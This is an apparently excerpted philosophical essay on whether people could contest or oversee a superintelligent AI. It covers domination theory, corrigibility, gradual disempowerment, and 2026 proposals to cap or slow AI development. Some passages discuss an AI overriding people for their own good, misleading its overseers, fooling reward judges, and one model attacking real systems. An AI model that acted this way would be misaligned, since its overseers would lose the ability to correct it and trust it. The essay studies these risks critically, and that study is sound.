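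Another way to resist premise 4 is to bind the AI with rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), the political theorist Frank Lovett once argued that power does not dominate if publicly known rules reliably constrain it, even if those rules are undemocratic. An AI that always followed a published order of disconnection would then not dominate the town, even if the residents had no say in that order. But Lovett accepted that, on this view, even a regime like apartheid might stop dominating people if it strictly followed its own rules, although it would still oppress them.

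Premise 4 also assumes that a superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. Sparrow calls this "an article of faith" in the literature on superintelligence and adopts it for the sake of argument. Rost likewise treats the capability gap itself as the source of domination, which would mean that institutional reform couldn't remove it. But if people kept effective control of the switches, the AI could be far more intelligent than they are without being their master. Sparrow explains what would be wrong with an AI that nobody could contest, but doesn't establish that a superintelligence has to be one.

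### Is it always bad to have a master?

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence might dominate people and asks whether this would be so bad. Luck compares it to God as many philosophers have conceived of him, all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. God could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could stop or overthrow him, so Sparrow's reasoning implies that we should want God not to exist. Luck expects many people to reject that conclusion, including some who don't believe in God, and can find no difference between God and a friendly AI that would make Sparrow's argument apply only to the AI.

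This argument will not persuade anyone who accepts the conclusion. In the Bible, Job complains that there is no arbiter between himself and God, which is close to Pettit's complaint. God is also good by definition in this example, while people would have to find out whether an AI was good.

Luck also makes a secular argument. In this scenario, a friendly AI's inventions make people so decadent and fearful that they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxuries. If the AI can act against human interests, it stops the attack. Otherwise, humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. The first future is better, although the AI dominates people in it. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as we can have while something with the power to overrule us uses it only when that is right.

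Luck compares a benevolent AI that people could not contest to a parent. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that removing parents' unchecked power over their children would harm the children more than it helped them, because good care and intimacy depend on that power. But children grow up, and until then teachers, neighbours and courts monitor their parents, whereas adults would not outgrow a superintelligence and, by assumption, nobody could supervise it.

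The alien example concerns people who are about to harm others. It supports giving an AI the power to prevent atrocities, which is much less than the power to run everyone's heating.

Sparrow and Luck disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Sparrow grants that people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, but only if the benefits were spectacular. Luck grants that people would lose some freedom under a friendly AI, and is not particularly confident that it would be the right kind of master. Both therefore allow people to weigh freedom against other goods, which would require knowing how good the AI was.

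### An AI that cannot want to interfere

Perhaps developers could build an AI that was incapable of wanting to harm people. Sparrow is torn about whether it would still have the power to harm them. The AI could still harm people if it wanted to, which suggests that they would be at its mercy. Yet Sparrow also says that people could keep their freedom if the AI's design made such a desire impossible. He doubts that a machine with such limits would count as an agent. Luck replies that you are probably incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and you are still an agent.

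Pettit's theory of domination suggests that the answer depends on what stops the AI from doing harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that self-restraint does not reduce domination, but outside checks do, and so can an inner obstacle that "disables" the agent as a deep neurosis would. For example, a man who never hits anyone because he thinks it is wrong still has the power to do so, but he would lose that power if his arm went limp whenever he tried.

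Current training does not disable AI models in this way. Anthropic trains its models to avoid harming people, but Mythos 5 still attacked real systems. A superintelligence that could reason its way around a prohibition, or change its own training, would be like the man with principles.

Critics think Pettit's standard is too strict. A gentle giant could overpower his neighbours, and a nurse could hurt her patients. If both dominate the people around them, domination is so common that it is hardly worth complaining about. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman therefore suggests counting only actual or attempted interference. Defenders of Pettit can answer that the giant and the nurse face legal penalties if they attack anyone. Nobody could impose such penalties on an AI that was beyond human control.

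Pettit also distinguishes an agent that can interfere now, which dominates you however unlikely it is to act, from the possibility that such an agent might appear, which is an ordinary risk that should worry you in proportion to its probability. If the grid's AI were unable to interfere, the town would face only the risk that somebody might retrain or hack it. But if the company that built the AI already knew how to restore its ability to interfere, the company would dominate the town, because it could use that power whenever it chose.

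An AI that could not want to harm people might still overrule them for their own good. The AI that cut off the town to save the region might also turn down the residents' heating because it had concluded that cooler bedrooms were healthier. To rule this out, developers would have to make the AI unable to override people's decisions even when it was sure the people were wrong. A prior question is whether people would have any good reason to override the AI.

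### Reasons to defer

The standard case for deferring is Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he gives the example of two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator and agree to follow the ruling in place of their own judgment. If each then reconsidered the case before deciding whether to comply, the arbitrator would serve no purpose.

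The residents already have a reason to prevent a regional blackout, because they would lose power too. If the AI predicts blackouts better than they do, they will usually do better by accepting its decisions.

Raz's account does not give anyone unlimited authority. He suggested that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety. Similarly, the hospital's staff might know better than the AI which wards cannot go without heat. Raz also excluded matters in which deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly, perhaps including whom to marry.

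People can also defer without ignoring every mistake. Raz pointed out that an error can be small but clear. If you add up thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and get a whole number, anyone can see that the answer is wrong without redoing the sum. An error of several thousand might be impossible to detect without checking every step. Likewise, the residents could tell that an order to disconnect a town that had already lost power was a mistake, but they might miss a much more harmful mistake.

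Others defend deference by its results alone. The philosopher Richard Arneson argues that nobody has a right to rule except as a means to the best outcomes, and applies this to democracy too. If the grid's AI saved 500 more lives every winter than the best human operators could, people who insisted on human control would have to justify the additional deaths.

Both arguments require evidence about the AI. In a 2006 article, Raz added that people must be able to know whether an authority is legitimate, because otherwise those who obey it will do better only by luck. Arneson's comparison requires an estimate of how many people would have died under human control, and after twenty years of automation that estimate might come from the AI itself.

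A government could get better evidence by introducing the AI in half of its regions, chosen at random, and comparing the two halves for several years. It would have to run this trial while the government still had human operators. A good record would still not prove that the AI would behave well once nobody could replace it.

### What makes the expert the boss?

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that political questions can have right answers and that some people know them better than others. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he denies that this knowledge gives them a right to rule, replying to the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that political authority needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people disagree about who the experts are and what hidden biases they may have.

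The residents could therefore agree that the AI was the best forecaster in the country and still reject its rule. However, their doubts about its expertise would be less reasonable if independent engineers had checked its decisions for decades and found almost no mistakes. Estlund's objection is strongest when people cannot judge the AI's record.

Estlund also allows for authority without actual consent when refusing consent would be wrong. After a plane crash, for example, passengers should follow a competent flight attendant's instructions for helping the injured. The AI might have this kind of authority for a few minutes while the network is close to collapse, but twenty years of control would be hard to justify in the same way.

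The political scientist Robert Dahl examined Plato's idea of rule by wise guardians in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). Guardians would have to know what was good for people, want to bring it about and know how to do so. Dahl argued that technical knowledge could not be enough, because important decisions also involve moral judgments and choices about risk.

Suppose disconnecting the town would certainly leave 5,000 households without power, while keeping it connected would have a 1 in 200 chance of blacking out a million. On average, 5,000 households would lose power either way. The AI's estimate of 1 in 200 might be perfect, but no forecast can determine whether a certain loss for a few is better than a small risk for many.

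A superintelligence might claim that it understood people's values better than any politician did. People would need some way to check this, perhaps by comparing its predictions with what citizens decided after long discussion. Dahl accepted relying on experts, but he distinguished delegating decisions to them from giving up final control. A patient, for example, can follow a doctor's advice but remain free to find another doctor. Dahl also valued what people learn by governing themselves, which they would lose under any guardian, however good its record.

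Another objection is that people are entitled to reasons they can understand. The philosopher Rainer Forst holds that everyone has a right to justification, and that those who dominate others exclude them from giving and receiving reasons. An AI whose reasoning nobody could follow might exclude the town in this way without any ill will.

But the residents might accept a simpler reason, such as "This system was right in 990 of its last 1,000 decisions", which they could understand without understanding any of those decisions. It would count as a justification only if someone other than the AI could confirm the figure.

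### Holding a power without understanding it

A corrigible superintelligence would yield when told to, but whether this gives people back their freedom depends on who can give the orders. If it obeys only a government ministry, everyone else is still subject to the ministry's power, and the ministry now has a superintelligence to use.

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a post on an online forum, is guardedly optimistic about a future in which one or a few people control a superintelligence. It argues that people tend to become better in good circumstances, and that near-perfect power and knowledge are the best circumstances of all. Even if power did make a ruler kind, nobody could remove that ruler. *Digital Domination* (2025) explains the republican remedy, "antipower", which lets people exercise power in return over those who govern them. People governed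 by an AI would need a right to start proceedings that could end in an order to the AI.

According to a rival theory, an AI's obedience could even make matters worse. The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the main evil is being inferior to other people, and that only individual human beings can be someone's superior in this sense. This seems to imply that a superintelligence nobody controlled would not make people inferior to anyone, while an obedient one might raise a few officials far above everyone else. Kolodny's remedies for inferiority include making officials accountable to citizens and giving citizens equal influence over decisions.

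Corrigibility is also a disposition of the AI. If the AI could stop obeying whenever it chose, people would be able to overrule it only with its permission. Pettit's theory would require either an AI that was unable to resist or a switch it could not reach.

Even if the switch is reliable, people might not know when to use it. Suppose the AI disconnects customers 1,000 times and is right in 980 cases. Human reviewers check every case and judge 80% correctly, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. They reverse 16 of its 20 mistakes, but also 196 of its good decisions. Their review does more harm than good unless the average mistaken disconnection is more than 12 times as harmful as the average mistaken reversal.

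The reviewers could instead reverse only the decisions that seem clearly wrong. If they then caught half the mistakes and reversed 1% of the good decisions, they would reverse about 10 bad decisions and 10 good ones. This would be worthwhile if a mistaken cut did more harm than a mistaken reversal.

Now suppose the AI has deteriorated and is right only half the time. The original reviewers, still correct in 80% of cases, would reverse 400 mistakes and 100 good decisions. The power to overrule an AI is most valuable when the AI is often wrong, so reviewers need to know its error rate to decide how readily to use that power. They could roughly estimate the rate from a sample of past cases that independent engineers had investigated thoroughly, provided the engineers could understand those cases.

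An obedient AI could also influence the orders it received by controlling what officials knew. Pettit's theory counts misleading people about their options as interference, so such an AI would still dominate the officials even if it followed every instruction.

Pettit's answer to a different problem suggests a partial solution. Critics object that citizens strong enough to control the state could also dominate any individual. Pettit replies that citizens who check a government have a ready response to each of a few situations, like lifesavers on a beach, but do not form a body that can plan whatever it likes.

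People could oversee a superintelligence in the same way. They might decide in advance that engineers will take control of the local power network whenever independent meters show that a hospital has had no power for an hour. The engineers would not have to understand why the AI had cut the supply, but they would need to know how to run the network, and they would sometimes undo a good decision. Such plans can cover only situations that people have foreseen, so the town would still depend on the AI's goodwill in all others.

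## Is there a tipping point, and can AI be kept short of it?

People would not have to depend on an AI's goodwill if they kept it from getting too far ahead of them, or never gave it powers they could not take back. But they would have to know how far ahead is too far. Discussions of AI often mention a "tipping point", which can mean a sudden jump in what AI can do, a level of capability at which oversight fails, or a loss that people cannot undo. Any of these could happen without the others.

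A sudden jump could come from recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's "intelligence explosion". *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Whether progress then takes off depends on how the gains change from one round of self-improvement to the next. Suppose the first round adds 10 points on some scale of capability, and each later round adds r times as much as the one before. If r is 0.8, the total gain never exceeds 50 points. If r is 1.1, the total reaches about 159 points after ten rounds and keeps growing without limit.

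The tipping point in this simple model is r = 1. Nobody would notice passing it, because after three rounds a project with r = 0.98 would have gained 29.4 points and one with r = 1.02 would have gained 30.6. Real research also needs chips and slow experiments, which could push r back down.

Oversight has no obvious point of sudden failure either. With a home advantage of 800 Elo points, an overseer's chance of success falls gradually, from 91% at a gap of 400 points to 9% at 1,200. Where "failure" begins depends on how many mistakes people can tolerate. If the gap widened slowly, the growing number of missed problems would be a warning, but if it went from 400 to 1,200 in a few months, people might not have time to react.

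*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence and every realistic way of regaining it. Parliament might still vote and ministers might still sign orders, but their decisions would not affect what happened.

A country could pass a tipping point without a superintelligence. Suppose it needs 200 engineers to run its electricity grid by hand, and only working engineers can train new ones. It has 1,000, hires no more because the AI does the job better, and loses 40 a year to retirement. In the twenty-first year, the number drops below the minimum. The AI has not changed that year, and there is no warning. The country could perhaps rebuild the skill from textbooks or with foreign help, but that would take years, and a town can last only days in a winter blackout.

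The claim that oversight of superintelligence is structurally impossible is true only if there is a level of capability beyond which oversight fails whatever people do. A jump in capability would only get AI to that level sooner, and people could permanently lose control of AI that is well below it.

### Losing influence without losing a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any jump in capability or any AI that seeks power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. First, people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. Second, the systems can't run without people, a dependence we rarely notice because it has always existed. Whoever is in charge therefore has to keep enough people fed, trained and willing to work. Even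 brutal regimes have tended to collapse when they failed to meet their subjects' basic needs.

In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, farmers, shippers and baristas supply a cup of coffee for their own benefit, and customers can pay for it mainly because they have jobs too. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. If AI did most jobs better and more cheaply, money would no longer go mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want.

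People could lose the ability to contest AI decisions without anyone intending it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't. Companies and students stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes AI even more necessary. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. People might try to use the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from replacing them would use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion. This weakens each system that might have restrained the others.

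Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. If the economy grows tenfold while people's share of income falls from 100% to 20%, people are twice as rich as before, but four fifths of the economy serves something else. This is relative disempowerment, and it might feel like prosperity. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

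*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises similar distinctions by the philosopher Adam Bales. AI dominates people if it actively exercises power over them, incapacitates them if it undermines their power to get what they want, and disenfranchises them if it plays the key role in determining humanity's future. On the slow route, people could be disenfranchised long before any AI dominated them.

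This means that making individual decisions contestable may not keep people in control. Even if every AI in the country were corrigible, every decision were open to appeal, and the town won its case, people could still lose their say over the country as a whole, because no single decision would cause the loss. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions is not enough, and they add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

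The slow route, though, only requires AI to be better value for money than people in most jobs, even if the capability gap is small. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the loss could be permanent, as premise 5 of the argument for impossibility requires, but competition would have caused it rather than superior intelligence as such.

### Would people put up with it?

The main objection is that people fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who compares society to a frog in slowly heating water. Jedlička argues that both scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In both, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although people usually respond to new technology by interpreting it, organising against it and passing laws about it.

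History provides plenty of examples. After the Chernobyl disaster, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and Italy shut down all its reactors within a few years. (Real frogs jump out of the water, too.)

But Italy had other sources of electricity. A country that could not supply electricity without AI would find it much harder to vote to give it up. Strikes, boycotts and tax revolts work by withholding something that others need, and on the slow route people have less and less to withhold. Jedlička's objection therefore seems strong for the early years and weaker later. It shows that the slide might stop, and that anyone who wants to stop it should start early.

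Jedlička does not expect a calm future either. The paper's "social singularity" is a sudden break in society that people cause by expecting advanced AI, whether or not it arrives. A bank run works this way, because depositors who fear that a sound bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. The public's reaction could therefore cause a tipping point while AI is still well short of any technical threshold.

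Countries that depend on oil offer some evidence about the mechanism. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares a government funded by AI profits to these "rentier states", which have little incentive to look after their citizens because most of their income comes from oil rents instead of their citizens' work. The paper says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is badly wrong about Saudi Arabia, a rich country that spends heavily on its citizens. But Saudis have never elected their national government, so the country looks more like a case of relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have no influence.

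Norway also has a lot of oil, but it was a democracy long before it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one. This suggests that existing rights can survive when the state finds another source of money. However, Norway still needs its workers, and a state run by AI might not. In both cases, the paper's advice applies that governments should pass such taxes before they lose their incentive to do so.

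### A slow loss without an alarm

People who would resist must first notice that something is wrong. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can in principle recognise a loss of economic or political power, but not a loss of control over their culture. Culture shapes the preferences people use to judge whether things are going well. If AI-generated stories, songs and companions gradually changed those preferences, people might never feel a loss. Elections and consumer boycotts would then do little, since both rely on people objecting.

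This may be true, but it is almost impossible to test. If contentment counts as a symptom, no survey could show that people are fine. People also change their minds for good reasons, and a medieval peasant would be appalled by much of what we want today. The argument is a reason to watch who or what is shaping culture, but we can't use it to decide when to act.

Economic figures are more useful. Workers' share of American income has been so stable that a fall from 60% to 45% within a decade would be hard to miss. But the early signs could still mislead. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete directly with autonomous AI. For some years, then, people who were good at using AI would gain the most, and output would grow quickly. By the time wages clearly lagged, workers would already have lost some of their power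 to object. David Collingridge described this in 1980 as a general dilemma of technology. We can't foresee a technology's harms while it is still easy to change, and by the time they are obvious, changing it is hard.

Obedient AIs could help people notice a tipping point before they reached it. An adviser loyal to the town could track thousands of small changes and warn residents that together these were reducing their influence. How much this helped would depend on whether the town's adviser was as good as those working for the opposing companies.

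People could also test whether they can still take over, instead of waiting until they feel a loss. If engineers had to run part of the grid by hand for one day every year, a failed exercise would clearly show that they were losing the ability, while some of the old engineers were still around to train replacements. A country could similarly decide in advance what it would do if the labour share fell below a certain figure, though neither measure would detect a change in culture.

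### OpenAI's proposal to limit the gap

If a large enough gap in capability between AI and people would defeat every safeguard, the obvious remedy is to keep the gap smaller. OpenAI, one of the companies closest to building a superintelligence, now proposes this. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed on 30 November 2026, says that AI should "maximize human empowerment". It treats this goal as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

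Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026) quotes Altman and Brockman on the central worry, that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This is close to the claim of structural impossibility, since better alignment would not solve the problem, but they say only that it "may" be so and offer no proof. They also say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, so they side with Sparrow in the dispute over whether to accept a kind master.

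The proposal would limit how far superintelligence exceeds people, though the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. It would also require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the first threshold is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and that monitoring is already getting harder.

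Constantin also notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that did not. They leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls their position a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

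That is a little harsh, but one ambiguity supports it. Human abilities could grow through better education or through better AI tools. If tools count, each new model makes its users more capable, which helps justify the next model, so the limit might never restrict anything.

### How perplexity works

A limit needs a measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki had proposed one eight days earlier. A language model reads a text and gives every possible next token a probability. To score the model, developers take a text that it did not see in training, look up the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the logarithms over all N tokens:

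loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose the model gave the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%. Its loss is 1.15 and its perplexity is 3.2, so its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 3.2 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a perplexity of 1.

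Pachocki defends this measure by arguing that predicting text and compressing it are mathematically equivalent, since a program that can guess what comes next needs to store only what it fails to predict. He thinks the many techniques developers use mostly make use of an intelligence that comes from training a very good compressor, so he would track the compressor's quality.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI has tracked its models' loss since at least 2019, and has measured it on its own unpublished code since GPT-3.5. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open problems in mathematics when it reached about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from 2.7 to 2.1. A limit based on loss would need very precise measurement, since a difference of a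 few hundredths could separate one kind of AI from another.

Perplexity does have advantages. Developers can measure it before they teach a model to act as an assistant or an agent. It also accounts for efficiency, which a limit on computing power does not. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee who considers it much better than computing power alone, because AI companies keep getting more out of the same number of chips. Better pretraining is one reason models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so limiting it might also help keep that reasoning readable.

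However, perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, not how the model compares with people. In 2022 the AI safety group Redwood Research found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even quite small language models. On this measure AI passed us years ago, when nobody had trouble overruling it. A given perplexity therefore doesn't correspond to a particular capability gap between AI and people, who would have to learn from experience which score was too good.

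### Anthropic's objections

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, responded for the company by publishing its loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

It excludes everything a model learns after pretraining, especially through reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models, along with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal capability index.

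| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 despite much better pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase makes the same point using OpenAI's graph, in which GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little despite being released almost three years apart. If companies had agreed in 2023 to stop at GPT-4's perplexity, they could still have built nearly everything that OpenAI released up to late 2025.

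Companies could also game the measure, since a developer can shift its model's loss by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. Each company tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels.

Finally, a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Training that rewards a model for its results can teach it to fool whoever judges those results. But models that gain their ability this way often need to write out long reasoning to use it, and monitors can read that reasoning. It isn't clear whether these models would be easier to oversee than ones that rely more on pretraining.

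Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much a cap could slow progress. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best models overall (margin of error 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading companies, a year of progress would take almost two years under a cap. Ivanov treats this slowdown as the most a cap could achieve, and doubts the result would hold exactly if companies put all their effort into other methods.

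Kaplan would rather combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two bear more directly on whether people can contest an AI's decisions, but they are harder to reduce to a number that rivals would accept. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan also mentions outside evaluators, while neither of OpenAI's essays does.

### Slowing down by days or months

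Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for slowing AI down rather than capping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up, though progress would "still seem fast". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make all leading developers wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days.

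A waiting period directly limits the pace of recursive self-improvement. Suppose one generation of AI takes 120 days to develop the next, and each later generation takes half as long as the last. Without a wait, any number of generations would arrive within 240 days. A 14-day wait limits them to 26 a year, and a 90-day wait limits them to four. The wait does not limit how much each generation improves on the last, and the company can keep using its previous model for research in the meantime.

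*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what these measures would achieve. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime and the later training run benefits from it. That figure is probably a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. All these figures are highly uncertain, but they suggest that the six-week delay, which attracted the headlines, would have the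 least effect.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei's offer amounts to slowing down to 85. Amodei had already called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that it can be built safely.

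Whether slowing down is enough depends on what people do with the time. Two extra months would help a company that had nearly finished a reliable monitor, but would be almost useless if, as Lifland believes, learning how to align a superintelligence will take many years.

### Proposals to stop

Lifland and the AI Futures Project want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed, they would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

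Others would prohibit superintelligence outright. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Control Inversion* (2025) that a superintelligence would take power from its makers instead of giving it to them. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposed a legal limit of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running one. Developers could still build powerful tools that did not combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy.

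MIRI's draft international agreement, from November 2025, is much stricter. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, make owners register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and check how those clusters were used. People could keep using existing AI.

A training run of 10^26 operations would be legal under Aguirre's limit but a hundred times too large for MIRI's. If efficiency tripled every year, developers could get the same result within MIRI's limit after a little over four years. MIRI's draft therefore bans research that would make training more efficient. This ban is much harder to police than the limit on training runs, because inspectors can find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city more easily than a few researchers working in an office.

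Shengjia Zhao, one of the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, warns that such measures work only if they are international, and could make things worse if done badly. A country that secretly broke the agreement might gain the sort of sudden advantage that makes deals between rivals fail. Still, this agreement would be between human governments, which can spy on each other, understand what they find and retaliate. If people think they won't be able to make a binding deal with a superintelligence, it makes sense to try to make one among themselves first.

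Other critics distrust the motives behind such proposals. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have led to accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Talk of godlike AI can advertise a product, and costly rules can keep out smaller rivals. When the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues objected that such letters spread hype and distract from harm that AI is already doing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains instead that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set an example of safety, and so induces everyone else to race as well.

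It is reasonable to be suspicious when companies propose to restrain themselves using a score that each calculates on its own secret code. Investors did not seem to think Anthropic had given up much, since Reuters noted that its shares rose about 8% on the day of Amodei's essay. But a company's claim can be true even if the company benefits from making it, and self-interest can't explain proposals like MIRI's, which would forbid the companies to train their next products.

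Even if AI development halted completely, people could still slowly lose the ability to contest AI's decisions. Under MIRI's proposed agreement, businesses could go on replacing staff with the AI they already have, and a government could let its last grid engineers retire without training replacements.
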